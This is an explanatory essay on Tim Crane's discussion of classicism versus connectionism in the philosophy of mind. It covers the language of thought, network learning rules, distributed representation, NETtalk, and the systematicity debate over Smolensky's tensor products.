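# Tim Crane on connectionism and classical computation in theories of mind

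## What is the language-of-thought picture that connectionism was meant to replace?

Classicism and connectionism are rival accounts of how human thought works. Classicists hold that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the head, much as an ordinary computer program operates on strings of characters. Connectionists hold that it consists of activity in a network of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells and joined by weighted connections.

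Tim Crane is a British philosopher of mind who held the Knightbridge Professorship of Philosophy at Cambridge before he moved to the Central European University. Much of his work concerns intentionality, the mind's capacity to be about things. His book *The Mechanical Mind* introduces the question of how a mind that belongs to the natural world of causes and effects can represent that world. Crane published it in 1995, revised it for a second edition in 2003, and reorganised it for a third in 2016. The book discusses connectionism after presenting the classical account. This discussion is on pages 154 to 162 of the first edition, in the section "'Brainy' computers" in chapter 4 of the second, and in chapter 8, "Mechanisms of thought", of the third.

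### The mechanical view of the mind

Crane begins with an ordinary belief, that President Nixon visited China. The belief is a state of somebody's mind, but it is about a man and a country outside that mind. In *The mechanical world picture*, the opening of the third edition's first chapter, Crane asks how a state of mind can be about anything, which is the problem of mental representation. A state that represents something can also be correct or incorrect. The belief about Nixon is true, while a belief that he visited the Moon would be false.

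Crane thinks most recent philosophers of mind share the mechanical view, on which the mind is a causal mechanism, a natural part of natural organisms, that works in a regular way. This view makes it puzzling how a mental state can be about anything, because the parts of a mechanism only push and pull on one another. A stone that rolls downhill is neither right nor wrong about anything, and it is hard to see how adding more causes and effects of the same sort could produce a state that is about China.

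Crane uses "mechanical" loosely, to describe a world of causes that follow natural laws or regularities. Seventeenth-century mechanists often also meant that bodies act on each other only by contact and that every event has a fixed outcome, but later physics refuted both ideas. Crane's view also does not require psychology to reduce to physics, a reduction he finds very implausible.

In *Consciousness and the mechanical mind*, the last chapter of the second edition, Crane reduces the mechanical view of the mind to one claim, that the mind is a causal mechanism which has its effects in behaviour. The view does not require that the mind be a computer. Crane calls computation "detail", along with everything else in the book's theories of mind. He leaves open whether the mind's architecture is connectionist, classical or some combination of the two, and does not think this counts against the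 mechanical view. A philosopher could reject symbols in the head altogether and still be a mechanist in Crane's sense.

In the first chapter of the third edition, Crane adds a stronger claim, that a mechanical explanation of the mind is committed to something like natural laws of psychology. One can accept that beliefs cause actions and still doubt that any genuine laws connect them. Crane calls the weaker claim, which doesn't require such laws, overwhelmingly plausible, and classicists and connectionists both accept it.

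### Rules that work by shape

The classical account takes its idea of a mechanism from the theory of computation. Alan Turing described the basic machine in 1936. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains, the machine has an endless tape divided into cells, and each cell is blank or holds one symbol from a finite alphabet. A scanner sits over one cell at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. It can write or erase a symbol, or move one cell left or right. The symbol beneath it and its current state alone determine which of these it does, and a "machine table" lists what happens for each combination.

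A very small machine can show the principle. Its tape holds three symbols, P, & and Q, where & means "and", and its scanner starts over the P in state 1. Using the following table, the machine changes "P & Q" to "P".

| State | Symbol under the scanner | Operation | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any letter | move right | 2 |
| 2 | & | erase it | 3 |
| 3 | blank | move right | 4 |
| 4 | any letter | erase it | stop |

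After four steps only P remains on the tape. The machine has carried out a valid inference from "Paris is in France and Rome is in Italy" to "Paris is in France". But the table contains nothing about Paris, truth or the meaning of "and". The scanner responds only to physical differences between marks, their "shape" in a broad sense that would include a difference of voltage in a chip. Yet whenever the starting sentence is true, the final one is true as well.

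That agreement between shape and truth depends on the machine's table of instructions. If the middle cell contains ∨, for "or", the machine stops at state 2 because it has no instruction for that symbol, and it leaves "P ∨ Q" unchanged. This is the right result, since "P or Q" does not guarantee P. If the table had one more line, for erasing ∨ too, the machine would run just as smoothly but would sometimes go from a true sentence to a false one.

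A symbol's syntax is the form by which a mechanism can process it, and its semantics is what it means. A classical architecture applies rules to structured symbols according to their syntax. Classicists hold that core mental processes are literally computations of this general kind, though nobody thinks that the brain is literally a Turing machine. Brains have finite memories, take in sensory signals and move muscles. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry also points out that classicists can allow many operations to run in parallel, so the popular contrast between serial computers and parallel networks does not separate classicism from connectionism. The implementation, meaning the lower-level machinery that carries out the computation, could be silicon, neurons, or pulleys and levers.

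### Sentences in the head

Jerry Fodor, the American philosopher who did most to defend the classical account, combined this notion of computation with the medieval idea of a mental language. William of Ockham developed a theory of mental language in the fourteenth century, and the idea was largely dormant until Fodor revived it in his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*. This language is usually called Mentalese. Its words combine into sentences, and the meaning of a sentence depends on what its words mean and how they are combined. Someone who infers that Moby Dick is a mammal moves from the Mentalese sentences for "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale" to the one for "Moby Dick is a mammal".

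According to the language-of-thought hypothesis, believing that *p* is standing in a certain relation to a mental sentence that means that *p*, and hoping that *p* is standing in a different relation to such a sentence. Philosophers use the terms "belief box" and "desire box" as placeholders for whatever roles psychology eventually discovers. On this view, thinking is a causal sequence of mental sentences. These sentences have real parts, so when someone intends that P and Q, part of the symbol in their head is of the same type as the symbol that occurs when they intend only that P. An earlier version of the entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998), includes the claim that operations on mental sentences are causally sensitive only to syntax, which makes the hypothesis a theory of computation.

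*The Language of Thought* (Crane, 1990) defends the hypothesis against some obvious objections but does not claim to prove it. Crane stressed that its supporters mean the talk of writing in the head "quite literally". On this view, if Albert believes that Arthur loves Agnes, his brain contains a symbol with parts for Arthur, for loving and for Agnes, and those parts turn up again in his other thoughts about Arthur or Agnes. The brain could store sentences in its electrochemical states, as computers store them in patterns of electrical impulses, so the symbol need not look like writing.

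One argument for the language of thought concerns inference. People who believe that if *p* then *q*, and who also believe that *p*, tend to conclude that *q*. Logic relates the contents of these beliefs, but something in the brain has to cause the conclusion. Crane calls this a "causal surrogate", an internal property that produces the effects appropriate to a state with a given content. Mental sentences would make good surrogates because their causal relations could mirror the logical relations between their contents, just as the four-line machine mirrors the step from a conjunction to its first half by erasing & and Q.

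In the 1960s Hilary Putnam proposed that each mental state is a machine state, like the numbered states in the table above. Ned Block and Fodor objected that a machine has finitely many such states, while a person could in principle think indefinitely many thoughts. Fodor's version avoids this problem by treating thoughts as sentences on the tape rather than states of the scanner, since a finite vocabulary can form endlessly many sentences. His later argument from systematicity draws on the same idea. It starts from the fact that anyone who can think that Anthony loves Cleopatra can also think that Cleopatra loves Anthony.

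None of these considerations is conclusive. As Crane saw, the need for causal surrogates does not by itself show that the surrogates are sentences. One has to add that mental processes require thoughts to have parts, and that the surrogates must have some corresponding structure. Crane noted in 1990 that people who favour connectionist models may deny that cognitive science needs the picture of a syntax-driven machine, but he left fuller discussion for elsewhere.

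Another objection is weaker than it seems. English words have their meanings because people use them in certain ways. If Mentalese symbols got their meanings that way, an interpreter in the head would have to use them, and it would need its own language and a further interpreter. Fodor answered that Mentalese symbols have their effects without anyone understanding them. The conjunction machine makes this believable, since nothing inside it has to interpret &. But if he is right, use can't explain how the symbols get their meaning, and Fodor admitted in 1985 that nobody had an adequate account of how they do.

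Daniel Dennett raised a different worry using a chess program. The designer of a rival program said that it "thinks it should get its queen out early", but no symbol in the program meant that. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies by distinguishing representations from the rules that govern them. In the conjunction machine, the tape carries symbols but not the table of rules. A system can follow a rule without containing a sentence that states it, so the hypothesis does not require a mental sentence for every tendency. This seems right, though it leaves less of the mind for Mentalese to explain than the slogan "thinking is symbol processing" suggests.

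One objection to Mentalese, the proposed language of thought, is that thinking does not feel like manipulating symbols. Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of early artificial intelligence, relied partly on this observation. Crane replies, on the computational theory's behalf, that it concerns processes nobody expects to find by introspection. He is not wholly satisfied with this reply, because the arguments for Mentalese start from common-sense observations about belief, so its defenders can hardly claim to have no interest in how minds seem to us.

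In 1983 Stephen Stich proposed that psychology could keep the syntax and do without the meanings. Crane's paper is mainly an argument against this proposal, and the argument depends on what "syntax" is. Fodor had explained syntactic properties as a kind of non-semantic property, something like shape. But a symbol in the brain has many non-semantic properties, such as its chemical make-up, that have nothing to do with syntax. And "The pope likes fish" has the same syntax in capitals as in small letters, although the shapes differ. Syntax concerns how parts combine into well-formed wholes. Crane concludes that if there is a language of thought, it must have semantics as well as syntax.

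### Computing a function and merely fitting one

A planet's path fits the equations of motion. An astronomer can use them to calculate where the planet will be next year, but it would be odd to think that the planet does the calculation too. Crane distinguishes in this way between instantiating a function and computing it. A function is a rule that pairs each input with one output. According to jzhao.xyz's *General Computability*, a reader's notes on the book, a thing instantiates a function if the function describes it, but computes the function only if it uses representations of the input and the output. On this definition, a computer is a device that processes representations systematically.

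Pocket calculators fit the definition well. Robert Cummins observes in *Interpretational Semantics* that the standard explanation of how such machines add appeals to representation as well as computation. Their keys and displays only stand for numbers. Fodor expressed the general point in the slogan "no computation without representation".

Suppose someone wrote a machine table that matched everything a person does. By Crane's reasoning, as the notes report it, this would show that the person instantiates a function, but not that the person computes it. Defenders of the language of thought make the further claim that the person does compute it, since they hold that thinking consists in processing symbols in the head.

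Not everyone accepts that computation requires representation. Campbell and Yang, in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, discuss an account of physical computation that many philosophers think too generous, because it implies that every deterministic physical system computes some function. Crane's definition excludes the planets, since their positions do not represent anything, but there may be other ways to exclude them. Piccinini (2008), in *Computation without Representation*, argues that a state is computational because of its function within a mechanism, not its meaning. If that is correct, the slogan is false, and discovering that the brain computes would be no evidence that it represents.

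On either view, a description of the machinery doesn't determine what its states represent. If & in the four-line table meant "or" instead of "and", the scanner would move exactly as before, but the machine would commit a fallacy by passing from "P or Q" to "P". The table doesn't determine which inference the machine is making. The question of what mechanism underlies thought is therefore separate from the question of what makes a state of that mechanism represent anything. Crane discusses them in separate chapters, "Mechanisms of thought" and "Explaining mental representation", and holds that the language of thought takes representation for granted.

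According to the 1998 Stanford Encyclopedia entry, many philosophers accept that thinking involves mental representations but reject, or stay neutral on, the claim that these have the structure of sentences. A connectionist can agree with Fodor that thoughts are about the world, and even agree with him on what makes them so, but still deny that there is any Mentalese.

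## How do connectionist networks work, and what is distributed representation?

A connectionist network consists of units joined by weighted connections, and has no tape, scanner or table of instructions like those of the conjunction machine. Each unit has a level of activation, usually a number between 0 and 1. When a unit is active, it makes the unit at the other end of a connection more active if the weight is positive and less active if the weight is negative.

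In the simplest networks, activation flows in one direction, from input units to output units. The input units take their values from outside the network, and the values of the output units are the network's answer. Most networks also have hidden units in between, which have no direct contact with the outside. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the input units stand for features such as having hooves or fangs, and the output units stand for kinds of animal.

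### How a unit learns

Each unit does the same small calculation. It multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and passes the total through a function that keeps the answer between 0 and 1. With *s* for an activation and *w* for a weight, a common version is:

total = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ + …

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

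A total of 0 gives an output of 0.5. Large positive totals give outputs near 1, and large negative totals give outputs near 0.

Suppose three input units have activations of 1, 1 and 0, and their connections to an output unit have weights of 0.3, −0.3 and 0.1. The total is 0, so the output is 0.5. If the correct output is 1, the weights need to change. One method of error correction is the delta rule:

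change in weight = learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × activation of the sending unit

With a learning rate of 0.4, the first two weights each rise by 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2. The third stays the same because its sending unit was inactive and contributed nothing to the error. The weights are now 0.5, −0.1 and 0.1, and the same input gives a total of 0.4 and an output of about 0.6. Training consists of many small corrections like this one, spread over many examples.

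Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a network without hidden units cannot perform some tasks. Suppose an output unit should switch on only when exactly one of its two inputs is active. It has to stay off when neither is active, so its threshold can't be below zero. Each weight must exceed the threshold by itself so that either input alone can switch the unit on. But then the two weights together also exceed the threshold, and the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are active.

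Hidden units remove this limit but make training harder, because the trainer knows the correct values only for the output units. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized in 1986, solves this problem by calculating how much each hidden unit contributed to the total error. It then adjusts the weights leading into that unit accordingly.

### Local and distributed codes

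The obvious way to represent cats, dogs and birds in a network is to give each animal its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each item, and each unit helps to represent many items. The table gives a small example with three units. Its last two columns show the output of the unit trained above, assuming that its training pattern, (1, 1, 0), represented cat.

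| Animal | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output before training | Output after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Bird | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

No unit here stands for "cat", and each unit is active for two animals. Suppose the output unit is learning which animals have whiskers. The correction was only for cat, but it also raised the outputs for dog and bird, because each shares an active unit with cat. The rise is useful generalisation for dogs, which have whiskers, but for birds it is interference that later training has to correct.

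In this code, every pair of animals shares exactly one active unit, so the pattern for cat is no more like the pattern for dog than the pattern for bird. A fourth unit, active only for cat and dog, would make those two patterns more alike. If its weight started at 0, the same correction would raise the total for dog by 0.4 and the total for bird by only 0.2. The network therefore generalises more between similar items, provided that similar items have similar patterns.

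In a subtler example from Hinton and colleagues, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will also tend to give that answer for gorillas. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the tendency weakens. This requires part of the pattern representing each ape to be the same for all apes, while the rest distinguishes one kind of ape from another. The corrections then detach the liking for onions from the shared part and leave it attached to the part specific to chimpanzees.

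Damage also affects a distributed code differently. If a local code loses its cat unit, no remaining unit represents cats. If the code in the table loses any one unit, the other two still have a different pattern for each animal. Some outputs shift because part of their total is missing, but in a network with hundreds of units each shift is small, so performance declines gradually.

Distributed codes can also be more precise, even though each unit alone is less precise. For example, units might record the position of a dot, with each unit active when the dot is in its own circular zone. The pattern of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and with large, overlapping zones it crosses more edges as it moves. Hinton and colleagues show that in a space of *k* dimensions, accuracy is proportional to *n* × *r*^(*k*−1), where *n* is the number of units and *r* is the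 radius of the zones. Doubling the radius therefore doubles the accuracy for a dot on a flat surface and multiplies it by 32 for a feature that takes six numbers to specify. The advantage disappears if many dots are close together, because each zone then contains several at once.

Crowding also affects the animal code. Activating any two of cat, dog and bird together gives (1, 1, 1), so the pattern doesn't show which two are active. One remedy is to use separate groups of units for separate roles, such as the animal that likes something and the thing it likes.

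### A network from the 1980s

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, described NETtalk, one of the best-known networks of the 1980s. It converts letters into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. It takes a window of seven letters as input and has to produce the sound of the middle one. Each position in the window has 29 units for letters, punctuation and word boundaries, which makes 203 input units. These feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Most of the output units stand for features of articulation, such as whether a sound is voiced, and the others mark stress and syllable boundaries. The input code is therefore local, while the output code is distributed. The network had 18,629 weights, including the thresholds of its units, and they began at small random values.

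The first training text was 1,024 words of a child's conversation. Early on, the network produced one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants, which sounded like babbling. After 50 passes through the text, it got 95% of phonemes right. It got 78% of phonemes right on 439 further words from the same child, without more training.

A larger version with 120 hidden units learned 1,000 common words and then scored 77% on a dictionary of 20,012 words. Even with further training, the network could not memorise the dictionary and had to rely on regularities in English spelling. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that the weights of the standard network could hold about 80,000 bits of information, whereas the dictionary needed nearly 2 million.

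To test the effect of damage, the researchers changed every weight by a random amount of up to 0.5 in either direction. Performance hardly changed, even though the average size of a weight was only 0.8. Larger disturbances reduced performance gradually, and retraining a damaged network took much less time than the original training.

DECtalk, a commercial system of the period, did the same job in a more classical way. It looked up common and irregular words in a table and applied pronunciation rules to the rest. NETtalk had no such table or list of rules. Still, Sejnowski and Rosenberg thought NETtalk was too simple to be a good model of how children learn to read, partly because children can already talk when they start.

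### Why networks looked like a rival to Mentalese

NETtalk learned when to pronounce *c* as in "cat" and when as in "city", but no part of it contains an explicit rule for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a similar network that Rumelhart and James McClelland trained to form the past tense of 460 English verbs. Like young children, it went through a phase of adding "-ed" to irregular verbs, producing forms such as "broked". Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that it did badly on some new regular verbs, and concluded that networks can match patterns but have trouble mastering general rules.

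Even if that objection fails, the absence of stored rules is weak evidence against Mentalese, because the conjunction machine's rules are not written on its tape either.

The lack of a fixed symbol for each concept is a more serious challenge. The language-of-thought hypothesis requires a symbol of the same type in Albert's head each time he thinks about Arthur. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of a book by the philosopher Andy Clark, Stich (1994) mentions two networks that lack such fixed symbols. In Paul Smolensky's network, the pattern for coffee varies with the situation in which the coffee occurs. Jeffrey Elman's network predicts the next word in a sequence, and each occurrence of a word has its own internal pattern because the context forms part of the pattern.

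A defender of Mentalese could reply that these patterns are variants of one symbol, as "THE POPE" and "the pope" are. But a reader can ignore the difference between capital and lowercase letters, whereas Elman's network uses the differences between its patterns to predict what comes next. The defender would still need to explain what makes the variants count as the same symbol.

Networks also suggest a different picture of the beliefs a person holds but is not currently thinking about. On Fodor's view, each such belief is a sentence in the belief box. Hinton and colleagues write that in a distributed memory "patterns which are not active do not exist anywhere". The weights allow the network to re-create a pattern from a partial cue, but each weight helps to store many patterns, so no memory has its own separate location. The same process can produce a plausible pattern that never occurred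 before, much as people sometimes "remember" things that did not happen.

Connectionist networks roughly resemble the brain, which consists of a vast number of connected cells. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most models leave out the differences between kinds of neuron and the effects of hormones and neurotransmitters. It is also unclear whether the brain has the reverse connections that backpropagation seems to need. Animals can also learn with much less repetition. An animal can learn to avoid a food after one bout of sickness, while NETtalk went through its training text dozens of times.

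Resistance to damage is a weaker argument for networks than their supporters often suggested. Stich cites a survey by Brian McLaughlin and Ted Warfield of studies that compared networks with classical programs for recognising patterns. The classical programs were about as accurate, learned much faster and also degraded gradually. Stich calls it a scandal that so many connectionists ignored such work.

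Not all connectionists set out to replace symbols. Hinton and colleagues saw distributed representations as a way of implementing the symbolic schemes of psychology and artificial intelligence, and thought it wrong to treat them as an alternative. They added that the symbolic description might capture only the coarse features of what the network does, so people can still disagree about how much the symbols explain.

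Martin Davies also saw a conflict between connectionism and common sense. In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought*, he argued that our ordinary conception of ourselves as thinkers supports the language of thought, which conflicts with connectionism. If he is right, evidence for connectionism could also be evidence against part of what we ordinarily believe about our own thinking. Crane did not take sides in *Consciousness and the mechanical mind* because he thought too little was known for anything but "a cautious open mind".

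### Which parts of a network represent?

Stich complained that Clark often wrote about what networks represent but never explained what he meant by it, including which parts of a network do the representing and what they represent. Stich agreed with Clark that the random weights of an untrained network represent nothing. So representation must begin at some point during training, but it is not obvious when, or in which parts of the network.

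Single units may be what represent things in a network. NETtalk's input units stand for letters and its output units for features of sounds because its designers assigned them those roles, but no one assigned roles to the hidden units. One hidden unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not match units in one trained network with units in another.

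Patterns of activation over the hidden units are better candidates for representations. The researchers averaged these patterns for each of 79 letter-sound pairings and then grouped the averages by similarity. Vowels separated completely from consonants. Three networks with different random starting weights ended up with entirely different weights but nearly the same groupings. This is good evidence that the patterns carry information about spelling and sound, and much of what Clark wrote suggests that he had such patterns in mind.

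Stich found this answer incomplete. The patterns change gradually during training, so representation must either begin at some arbitrary moment or come in degrees, which it does not do in language-of-thought models. He also asked when a network misrepresents something. NETtalk often confused the "th" of "thesis" with the "th" of "these". Its hidden pattern may have misrepresented the sound, or it may have correctly represented something vaguer that both sounds share. Some of NETtalk's supposed errors corrected inconsistencies in the training text. Whether those count as mistakes depends on whether its task was to match the text or to pronounce English.

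A network's weights hold everything it retains between one input and the next. This includes particular facts, such as the fact that chimpanzees like onions, which a classicist would put in a sentence on a Turing machine's tape. Activation patterns and weights therefore don't correspond neatly to the symbols on the tape and the machine's table of instructions.

William Ramsey suggested a more radical answer, that talk of representation adds nothing substantial to connectionist theories. Some later philosophers and scientists, partly inspired by connectionism, have tried to explain thinking without inner representations. Most connectionists, however, still take the pattern for "cat" to represent cats, though they deny that it is a word in a mental language.

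## Does the systematicity of thought show that the mind is a classical computer?

Anyone who can think one thought can think others made of the same parts. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this systematicity. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they used it to argue that the mind is not a connectionist network, except in the sense that a computer is a collection of circuits. Their argument runs as follows, with Crane's example in place of theirs.

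1. People who can think that Anthony loves Cleopatra can think that Cleopatra loves Anthony, and human thought is like this throughout.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of how the mind works has to explain it.
3. Classical symbols explain it. Both thoughts have the same parts, for Anthony, for Cleopatra and for loving, so anyone who has the parts and can combine them can have both thoughts.
4. If the two thoughts have no parts in common, the ability to have one gives no reason to expect the ability to have the other.
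5. No other explanation is available.
6. Therefore thoughts are symbols with recurring parts, and the mind has a classical architecture.

Fodor and Pylyshyn support the opening premise by comparing a native speaker with a tourist who has memorised a phrase book. The tourist may know how to say that the cat is on the mat but not that the mat is on the cat. Native speakers are never in that position, and Fodor and Pylyshyn think the same is true of thought. Nobody has what they call a "punctate" mind, one made up of, say, seventy-four unrelated thoughts.

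Connectionists could deny the older claim that people can in principle think indefinitely many thoughts. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out how badly people cope with sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The argument from systematicity avoids this dispute because it relies only on pairs of short thoughts that everyone agrees people can have.

Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed with connectionists that a network can implement a classical machine, limits of memory aside, so they did not claim that networks are incapable of systematic thought. Their argument instead poses a dilemma for connectionists. If a network's representations lack recurring parts, the network leaves systematicity unexplained. If they have such parts and the network's processes respond to them, the network only implements a classical system, and a psychologist can ignore it much as a programmer ignores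 circuits.

### Who loves whom

A distributed pattern does have parts, the activations of its units, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that these are the wrong kind. The word "Anthony" means something by itself and contributes that meaning to the sentence, whereas one active unit in the pattern for a cat need not mean anything. To meet the challenge, a network has to combine whole patterns, each with its own meaning, and encode how they fit together.

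Suppose two units represent Anthony by the pattern (1, 1) and Cleopatra by (1, −1). The obvious way to combine the patterns is to add them. But the sum is (2, 0) in either order, so it does not show whether Anthony loves Cleopatra or Cleopatra loves Anthony.

Hinton proposed using features that each stand for a person in a role, such as Anthony-as-lover. This removes the ambiguity, but Fodor and Pylyshyn object that it once again leaves systematicity unexplained. If Anthony-as-lover and Anthony-as-beloved are separate basic features, they are no more related to each other than either is to the feature of having a handle, so a mind could easily have one of them without the other.

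Smolensky's remedy, the tensor product, uses the same pattern for Anthony in both roles. Each role also has its own pattern, for example (1, 1) for the agent, who loves, and (1, −1) for the patient, who is loved. To bind a person to a role, the network multiplies each number in the person's pattern by each number in the role's. The products form a grid with a row for each number in the person's pattern and a column for each number in the role's. Four units can hold this grid. Adding two such grids gives the whole thought. This example omits the verb to keep the numbers small.

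| Thought | Agent's grid | Patient's grid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony loves Cleopatra | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] | [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] | [[2, 0], [0, 2]] |
| Cleopatra loves Anthony | [[1, 1], [−1, −1]] | [[1, −1], [1, −1]] | [[2, 0], [0, −2]] |

The two thoughts now have different patterns, and the network can recover the agent from either. It multiplies each row of the grid by the agent pattern, adds up the products, and halves the result. For [[2, 0], [0, 2]], the top row gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2 and the bottom row gives 0 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 2. Half of (2, 2) is (1, 1), which is Anthony. For [[2, 0], [0, −2]], the same steps give (2, −2), and half of that is (1, −1), which is Cleopatra. The patient doesn't affect the result because the products of the two role patterns sum to zero: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Adding loving as a third role would require role patterns of at least three numbers.

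The network can even work on the whole grid without recovering the pattern for either person. If it reverses the signs in the second column, "Anthony loves Cleopatra" becomes "Cleopatra loves Anthony". The same operation works for any two people, since it swaps the role patterns and leaves the people's patterns unchanged. In that respect the network resembles the conjunction machine, which goes from "P & Q" to "P" whatever P and Q mean.

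### Are the parts really there?

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, rejected this solution. They held that one expression is a classical part of another only if it occurs whenever the other occurs. Anyone who writes "Anthony loves Cleopatra" has also written "Anthony". But the grid [[2, 0], [0, 2]] has no row or column that reads (1, 1). It is also the sum of other bindings, such as (2, 0) bound to (1, 0) plus (0, 2) bound to (0, 1), so the numbers alone do not single out Anthony and Cleopatra as its parts. They concluded that the grid may represent a structure but does not have one, and that absent parts cannot cause anything.

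Smolensky later announced that the problem was solved in principle by patterns that encode classical trees, which are branching diagrams of how a sentence's parts combine. Fodor (1997) replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that the solution still didn't work.

The point about causes looks weaker than the point about parts. Later units with fixed weights of one half can recover whoever is the agent, and reversing the signs in a column has the right effect for every pair. So who loves whom regularly affects what the network does next, even though no unit or group of units represents Anthony alone. Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), notes that Fodor and McLaughlin never really argue that such processing is impossible, and mostly ask how else it could work. David Chalmers claimed to have built a network that processes structure correctly without first extracting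 the parts. Aydede saw serious technical difficulties in this work and thought the question was still open.

Aydede mainly argues that the answer doesn't matter to the language of thought hypothesis. The hypothesis requires structured representations and processes that respond to their structure, and how the brain physically realises that structure is a matter of implementation. On this view, if Smolensky's networks succeed, they are a new and interesting kind of language of thought. The philosopher Tim van Gelder disagreed, because he took classicists to be committed to representations that literally contain their parts.

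Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, reaches a conclusion similar to Aydede's but criticizes the original argument more strongly. He thinks the argument works against networks in which every representation is a single unit, since nothing about one unit guarantees that another exists. But Fodor and Pylyshyn extended it to distributed representations in a single sentence of a footnote, and Lormand does not think the extension succeeds. He defends their conclusion for a different reason, which is that the tensor-product networks do contain structured symbols.

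If Aydede is right, the language-of-thought hypothesis is harder to refute but less informative. A tensor product fits Aydede's definition much better than it fits the literal writing in the head that Crane described in 1990. Someone who defends the hypothesis by pointing to networks like Smolensky's has given up some of what made it a bold claim about the brain.

### Does it matter if networks only implement symbols?

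Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accept that connectionism is a theory of implementation but deny that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. They argue that classicists and connectionists disagree about whether psychologists can explain thinking without knowing what machinery carries it out. The disagreement cannot be about structure, they point out, because connectionists had been building structured representations since the early 1980s.

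One of their examples is addition. A classical program could add two numbers by repeatedly subtracting 1 from the first and adding 1 to the second until the first reaches zero. Adding 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 this way takes a million rounds. Most people do the sum in under a second, and some connectionists had estimated that the brain has time for only about 100 sequential steps in that period. Even if that estimate is ten or a hundred times too low, neurons are too slow for people to add this way.

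Everyday reasoning is a less technical example. Someone who sees Fred walk past at nine every morning expects him to buy a newspaper, but not on Christmas Day, and not if Fred is being mugged or is already reading one. A classical system needs rules for all such exceptions, and the list has no obvious end. Chater and Oaksford suggest that a network which generalises by similarity handles many of these cases without a list, though they concede that such work was at an early stage.

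Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that machinery affects speed or resistance to damage. They could say that these are facts about performance and do not affect the structure of thought. Still, the reply weakens one side of the dilemma, because a network that implements symbols may also explain which inferences people find easy and what mistakes they make, and psychologists have good reason to care about that.

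### Classical systems can be unsystematic too

A more damaging objection is that classical architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity either. A program could build sentences of the form "X loves Y" from stored symbols, with rules that allow "Anthony" only in the first position and "Cleopatra" only in the second. It would be classical, since it has recurring parts and rules that respond to form, but it could represent Anthony as loving Cleopatra and not the reverse. To make it systematic, its designer would have to add a rule that any name may fill either position.

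Fodor and McLaughlin had complained that networks can be trained to recognise one of the two sentences without the other, so a network that is systematic is so only by luck. They wanted the architecture to guarantee systematicity as a matter of natural law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that classical architectures cannot meet that demand either, and that nobody has yet found a weaker demand that classical architectures meet and networks do not. This seems to be the most serious problem with the argument. Symbols with recurring parts make systematicity easy to achieve, which counts in their favour, but the explanation in premise 3 needs an extra assumption about how the parts may combine. A connectionist is entitled to extra assumptions too, for instance about training.

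Evolution might supply the missing guarantee. Lormand imagines an insect with just four thoughts: that there is warm food, cold food, warm water or cold water nearby. Natural selection could have wired in each thought separately. This explanation doesn't extend to people, because someone who knows of a hundred people can think 9,900 thoughts of the form "X loves Y", where X and Y are different people, and the list grows with each new person they learn of. Evolution could only have produced a general mechanism for combining ideas, and we would still need to explain what that mechanism is.

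### Crane's verdict and the appeal to common sense

In the 2003 edition, in *Consciousness and the mechanical mind*, Crane keeps a "cautious open mind" because he thinks too little is known to choose. He contrasts this with a dispute about how people understand one another's thoughts, which he suspects nobody has yet stated sharply enough. He evidently regards the question about architecture as clear but unanswered. The exchange over tensor products suggests that the question was less clear, since writers who agreed about how Smolensky's networks function disagreed about whether those networks had a language of thought.

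The main changes announced for the third edition concern the setting in which thought occurs, which Crane emphasizes more throughout the book. He added a chapter on externalism, the view that what people think depends partly on their surroundings, and on the idea that the mind extends into the body and the environment. He doesn't offer a new verdict on connectionism in these changes, but they do make the mind's inner machinery a smaller part of his account.

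Crane finds systematicity among the common-sense observations behind the arguments for Mentalese. He writes that a person who believes that Anthony loves Cleopatra "must *ipso facto*" have the concepts needed to entertain the thought that Cleopatra loves Anthony. That phrasing makes systematicity sound more like part of what it means to have the belief than a discovery about minds. If systematicity is true by definition, it may need no explanation, and Fodor conceded that it would then provide no argument for Mentalese.

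Lormand has a good answer to this. Suppose that nothing counts as the thought that Anthony loves Cleopatra unless the thinker can also think that Cleopatra loves Anthony. There could still be creatures that have a state just like the first thought but can't have the second. Lormand calls such states "pseudothoughts". People never seem to have mere pseudothoughts, and a definition can't explain why not. Brian McLaughlin also defended the challenge in *Systematicity redux* (2009), which appeared in a journal issue on Fodor that he and Crane edited. He argued that thought is systematic once one spells out properly what that means.

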